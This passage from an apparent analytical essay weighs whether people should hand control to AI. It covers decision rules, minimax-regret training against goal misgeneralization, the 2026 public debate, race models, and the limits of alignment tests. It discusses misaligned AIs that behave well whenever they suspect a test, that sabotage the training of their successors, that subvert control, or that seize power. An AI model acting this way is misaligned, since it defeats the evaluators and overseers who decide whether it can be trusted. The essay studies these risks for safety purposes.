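Absolute priority works for shutdown because the instruction is clear and the AI can be sure of obeying it. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that people can make shutdown safe by preparing for it, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. Absolute priority works much less well for harms that the AI can only make more or less likely. The researchers give the example of a robot whose highest rule is not to kill. It might refuse to drive out for coffee because any car journey carries some chance of a fatal accident. People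 deciding whether to hand over control are more like this robot, since they have no option that is certain to avoid catastrophe.

The proof also assumes that the AI has the preferences its designers chose. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an AI could easily fail to learn this priority from examples, so they would rather build it in. A misaligned AI might not have this priority at all. And a society that had already given up the skill or the institutions to run things itself would gain little from a working off switch.

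### Training an AI to minimise regret

Developers can also use a worst-case rule during training to make misalignment less likely. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried this on a failure in which an AI learns a goal that resembles the intended one in training but differs from it later.

In their main illustration, a simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of 1,000, a mouse that has learned to run to the corner and ignore the cheese still succeeds 99.9% of the time, so training for the highest average score does little to change this behavior. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after training, the same mouse usually fails, although it still runs through mazes well.

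Under minimax regret, a second program searches for the mazes where the mouse's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is largest, and the mouse trains on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese has the maximum regret whenever the cheese is not where it is heading, so it keeps training on such mazes until it learns the right goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the mouse's largest expected regret within 0.01 of the lowest possible, its average score will be within 0.01 of the best for any mixture of the available mazes. Training for the highest average score does not guarantee this when the mazes that expose the wrong goal are rare enough.

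Maximin would be a worse training rule. A program looking for the mouse's lowest score could keep choosing mazes in which nobody can reach the cheese. The mouse would always score 0 and learn nothing. Regret in such a maze is also 0, because no better result was possible, so a program looking for high regret would move on to mazes where the mouse could have done better. Menu dependence does no harm here, since each maze has a fixed best score.

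The experiments compared the two approaches in simple, procedurally generated grid worlds. The standard method, which draws training levels at random from a fixed distribution, produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. Regret-based methods did so less often, and the more advanced ones did better than the earlier ones. They still failed in some cases, partly because they didn't always find the policy with the lowest regret.

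These experiments test how an AI learns to choose, so they don't settle whether people should hand over power to it. If the method worked as well on advanced systems, that would be a reason to lower p, but people would still need a rule for how low p must be before they hand over power. An agent in a grid world also has no opportunity to deceive its trainers or escape their control.

The proof also requires that developers can train the AI in the situations that reveal a wrong goal and score its behaviour there correctly, which may not be possible for a handover. In the mouse example, they only have to move the cheese. For an AI that would behave well until it had lasting power over people, the revealing situation is the handover itself. Developers could simulate a handover, but an AI that recognised the simulation might behave well for that reason alone.

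## The dispute of 2026 over handing control to AI

In 2026, researchers, executives and commentators began to argue openly about whether people should hand control to AI. Some think a handover may soon be the least dangerous option, or that AIs would make better decisions. Others would refuse even if that were true. Hardly any of them name a decision rule, so this section infers which rules their arguments fit.

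### When the alternatives look worse

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny of Redwood Research considered whether developers who are badly short of time should let AIs do virtually all the work of building successor AIs, dealing with outside dangers and making strategic decisions. They say that doing this in a rush "poses huge risks", and they would much rather gain time for safety work. If that is impossible, they think handing over the work is probably the best strategy left.

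Greenblatt and Stastny would hand over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, because they expect smarter AIs to be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. An AI no cleverer than a top human expert might still work more than 30 times as fast. It would only need to be good enough to make its successors wiser and better aligned, provided they did the same for theirs. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that such a self-correcting process is possible, but much less sure how hard it would be to start.

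The essay's handover is also more limited than the one in the handover table. The AIs would stay answerable to some group of people, who would still decide long-run questions such as how to govern the Earth. And the essay mostly assumes that someone has already made sure the first AIs aren't scheming, though the risk of scheming is a large part of what p, the probability of misalignment, is supposed to measure.

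The case for an early handover is strongest when there is far more safety work than people can do in time. Suppose a company's rival is three months from building an AI that can rapidly improve itself. If preparing for that would take human researchers 25 years, AIs would have to do the work 100 times as fast. If people insisted on checking every step, the AIs would spend most of their time waiting. The company could train a smarter AI to catch up, but that would use up more of the three months and make scheming more likely.

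This argument compares two risks. Let r be the probability that keeping control ends in permanent catastrophe because of somebody else's AI, and suppose that an aligned AI with full authority would prevent this. Leaving partial delegation aside, the options on the handover table are now worth:

- Keep control: 40 × (1 − r).
- Full handover: 100 × (1 − p).

Someone who wants only to minimise the probability of catastrophe, as under Roy's safety-first rule with a very low floor, would hand over control whenever p is below r, while someone who maximises expected value would do so whenever p is below 0.6 + 0.4r. If r is 0.3, these limits are 0.3 and 0.72. Greenblatt and Stastny seem closer to the first approach, because they write mostly about reducing total risk. Maximin doesn't favour either option, because both can end at 0.

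The comparison leaves out timing. A handover that goes wrong next month rules out any other remedy, whereas a danger six months away may never arrive, because the rival could fail, governments could step in, or the companies could agree to slow down.

### AIs as better decision-makers

In a guest essay for the research group Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog favours handing control to AI even without an emergency, arguing that AIs could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. The essay compares three futures: a world organised around the right values, a world organised around a compromise between reasonable values, and an unguided world that resembles the present one. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that the unguided world, which people would probably get by keeping control, has less than a tenth of the value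 of the compromise world.

Given those guesses, someone who maximises expected value would accept a very high risk of catastrophe. If the best world is worth 100 and catastrophe 0, keeping control is worth less than 1, so a handover that leads to either the best world or catastrophe would be worthwhile even with a 99% chance of catastrophe. That is more than the 97% in Bostrom's simplest calculation. If there are no moral truths to discover and the compromise is the best that AIs could achieve, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe is 90%. Someone who thinks that people would achieve half the best possible value on their own would accept no more than 50%.

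The essay asks for strong evidence, before any handover, that the AIs have no hidden aims. Such evidence could be consistently good behaviour when they had important opportunities to misbehave, or a reliable way to read their motives from their internal workings. The AIs should also have stable preferences, which the author says current models lack, and should first prove themselves on smaller jobs such as running a company.

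These conditions make sense if waiting loses little, because a later handover would still gain nearly all of a very long future. On the essay's own numbers, they are harder to justify if waiting might mean the handover never happens. The author sees this problem and is therefore wary of short-term measures against a handover.

One objection to a handover is that it would disenfranchise people. The essay answers that voters already hand power to elected representatives. But voters can remove their representatives at the next election, and they couldn't reverse a permanent handover. The essay also suggests a deal in which people keep the resources near Earth while AIs decide what to do with distant space. That would leave people in charge of most of what they care about now, provided the AIs kept to the deal.

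### Self-government as a limit

Some opponents object to being ruled by an AI however well it rules. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to take permanent control. He didn't want this, but he saw no other possible result of building superintelligence and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo replies that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

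One way to turn this objection into a rule is to exclude any option that permanently ends self-government, then compare the rest. Unlike a worst-case floor, this rule would exclude full handover even if people knew for certain that the AI was aligned, in which case handover would guarantee 100 and meet any floor. People would then need another rule to choose between partial delegation and keeping control.

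Someone could instead count the loss of self-government against full handover. If this loss reduces the value of full handover to an aligned AI from 100 to 75, partial delegation is equally good with an aligned AI and better by 25 with a misaligned one, so nobody needs to estimate p to reject full handover. But if the loss reduces the value only to 90, full handover has the highest expected value when p is below 0.375.

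An absolute rule against handing over control is hardest to defend if refusing would almost certainly lead to extinction, since people would then govern themselves for only a little longer. The employee Teslo met seems to believe that people face something like this choice. Whether he is right depends on what other options people have.

In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this attitude the industry's "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, even if they don't think it is good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own. If a handover were inevitable, people would have nothing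 to decide, and believing it inevitable could stop them from looking for alternatives.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has found only one alternative to a handover that he considers less doomed, which is not to build superintelligent AI. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Being Against Handoverism*, he argues that the other proposals are either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. One comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who hopes that people can stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz points out that this would require limiting the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce a limit.

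Mowshowitz reaches a different conclusion from Greenblatt and Stastny, but he also seems to be looking for the least dangerous plan. Greenblatt and Stastny say they might be happy with a pause of several decades for alignment work, but they expect it to be harder to achieve. So the disagreement is at least partly about whether governments could stop everyone from building superintelligence. A ban that worked would lower r, which would make keeping control safer.

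### What Amodei said and what others say he believes

The argument reached a wider public on 25 November, when Madison Mills wrote in Axios that many people at Anthropic think superintelligent AI should take over some of humanity's decisions (*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills 2026). Her anonymous sources described a consensus among "some employees" that people will, and in many cases should, hand over authority.

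Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had told *The New York Times* that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

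Amodei replied on X the same day. As quoted in Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient. Taken literally, "never" makes self-government an absolute limit that no gain in safety could outweigh.

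He also said the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Most of the remarks Mills quoted are about completing tasks, though the passage about distributing resources comes closer to governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post didn't address those remarks.

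The distinction is useful, but some tasks themselves give an AI power. In Kokotajlo's scenario, designing the next AI gives Agent-4 its chance to take over the world. Amodei treats this task as an exception and wants meaningful human supervision of AIs that build their successors, because AI capabilities could otherwise grow faster than people can control.

Rival executives had already spoken against a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept one, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of adopting slogans about human control without substantially changing what they build. According to Constantin (2026), *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. In public, the executives mostly agree that AIs should not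 govern, but their companies all sell systems that take over more and more work.

Connor Williams did not accept the denial. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), he argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz, who opposes a handover, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He called the Axios framing uncharitable, since some decisions will obviously go to AIs and many already have. Axios stood by its report.

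The public quotations support a narrower claim than the one in the headline. Amodei wants AI to make many important decisions, and some of his employees reportedly want to go further. It is uncertain how many people share the employees' view. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing it.

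The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a different objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026). He argues that a company trying to build machines that replace people can't call its approach democratic, because nobody voted for that and nobody would. If self-government is an absolute limit, it arguably applies to the decision to build the system as well as to the final transfer of power.

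### Whether keeping control is still safe

The original handover table assigns keeping control a guaranteed payoff of 40. This assumes people can keep control if they choose to, but competition may prevent them.

People could lose control without a sudden takeover or anyone choosing a handover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that as AI replaces human work and judgement, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Voting and consumer choice weaken, and institutions that no longer depend on people have less reason to serve them. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who thinks a handover is easy to oppose in principle, but that organisations have succeeded by giving more of themselves to AI.

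Rivals may also hurry because they are afraid of each other. *The Suicide Region*, a paper from December 2025, models the race to build highly capable AI as a *preemption game*, in which each side gains by moving before the other. Let F be the value of moving first, S the value of moving second, q the probability that the technology causes a catastrophe, and D the loss from that catastrophe, which falls on both sides. Then:

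- Moving first is worth F − qD.
- Moving second is worth S − qD.

The difference is F − S. The catastrophe, D, cancels out, so each side would rather move first than second however terrible it is. Both might still prefer that nobody moved. The title refers to situations in which rational rivals do something they expect to leave them worse off, because they expect to lose even more by being second.

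A similar problem can arise with the handover table. Suppose two countries can each hand over control, and p is 0.7 for both. If the AI is aligned, the country that moves first gets 100 and the other gets 20. If it is misaligned, both get 0.

| What happens | Expected payoff for this country |
|---|---:|
| Neither country hands over | 40 |
| This country hands over first | 30 |
| The other country hands over first | 6 |

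A country with no rival would keep control. If it has a rival, keeping control is worth 40 − 34s, where s is the probability that the other country will hand over if this one doesn't. This is less than the value of handing over, 30, once s is above about 29%. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore hand over a society to an AI that is probably misaligned because of a 30% chance that the other country will do it first.

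The result depends on the danger being the same whichever country moves first. A country whose AI is much more likely to be aligned has a further reason to hurry, and every country may believe this of its own AI. A penalty that falls only on the first mover, such as legal liability, would not cancel out as the shared catastrophe does.

Better information about rivals could help too. In the example above, inspections that reduced s from 40% to 10% would make keeping control the better choice, even if nobody learned anything new about p. *Racing to Ruin*, summarised in the newsletter Import AI (2026), models two firms whose progress raises the chance of an event that permanently reduces everyone's profits to zero. In the model, the firms' ability to slow down together depends mostly on whether they can see each other's progress and believe that the other is trustworthy and rational. However,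 the model assumes that the firms know how the danger grows with their technology, and real developers don't know this.

### How likely a bad handover is

The newest estimates have done little to narrow the range of views on the chance of human extinction from AI. The specialist forecasters of 2022 typically put it below 1%, while *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats extinction as the expected result. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco put the chance at 10% or higher, much as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger does. The Chinese article *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (Huxiu, 2026) points out that Hubinger's figure is only a personal forecast and that Silicon Valley has a motive to present itself as the sole guardian of a dangerous technology. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly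 keep expanding at full speed for long.

Even an accurate forecast of extinction wouldn't give p, because forecasters average over futures in which people hand over control and futures in which they don't. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, the chance of a handover is 50%, and AI can cause extinction only after a handover. The chance of extinction given a handover is then 20%. The probability that a handover goes badly would be higher still, because a misaligned AI might take power and leave people alive.

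Tests of the AI itself are an alternative to forecasts, but good behaviour in them is less informative when the AI suspects a test, because a misaligned AI would then have a reason to behave well. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model is misaligned, since an aligned AI could notice the same clues.

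Suppose p is 0.5 before testing and an aligned AI always passes. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Chance that a misaligned AI passes each test | p after one pass | p after 100 independent passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1% | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 33% | Almost 0 |
| 96% | 49% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The 96% row describes a misaligned AI that behaves well whenever it considers that it might be in a test, and badly otherwise. One pass is then almost no evidence that an AI is aligned. A hundred passes would be strong evidence, but only if the tests were independent, and they probably aren't. Tests by the same team may share the same clues, and an AI waiting for an unmistakable chance to seize power would pass all of them. Nobody knows which row is right, so the reliability of the tests is unknown, like that of the safety report.

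### Evidence that could narrow the range

The safety organisation Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with the same access as employees. Its September essay, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that testing the finished model is not enough, because some of the worst risks arise inside the company long before release, for example if an AI sabotages the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's own monitoring and its response to warning signs. Apollo says tests of the finished model could not have caught the causes of incidents such as the July attack by OpenAI's test agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

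A second essay, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), sets out four claims that developers should be able to make with confidence before they continue. They concern subversion, meaning an AI's attempts to undermine the methods people use to align and control it or its successors:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
- The AI never attempted it while working inside the company.
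- People would detect it in the AI's reasoning.

Only the second depends mainly on how the AI behaves in tests. Evaluators can examine the first by studying what the training rewarded, regardless of what the AI suspects. How much the third counts depends on the fourth, because a record without incidents means little if nobody could have noticed an incident.

Apollo has begun to check these claims at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months there. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed the project, and that outside researchers think the limits could prevent a definitive finding. But Apollo secured the right to explain those limits publicly, so readers should be able to judge how much to trust a favourable result.

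Developers could also measure how reliable the tests are by training some models to have hidden bad aims, then asking evaluators who don't know which models these are to identify them. If the evaluators missed one in a hundred, the first row of the table would be a reasonable guide, at least for AIs of that kind. But an AI that became misaligned by accident might be harder to catch than one deliberately trained to be misaligned.

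*Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) warns that tests of current models can't show how the next generation will behave, and Apollo now prioritises studying how scheming changes as training is scaled up. The limits of testing matter most for a permanent handover, because people would have to trust the AI's successors as well as the AI they had tested.

According to Mowshowitz, Apollo has also warned about handover inside AI companies and called for reports to the government on how much of AI development those companies have automated. Such reports could show officials that a partial delegation was turning into a full handover while people could still stop it, though they wouldn't reveal p.
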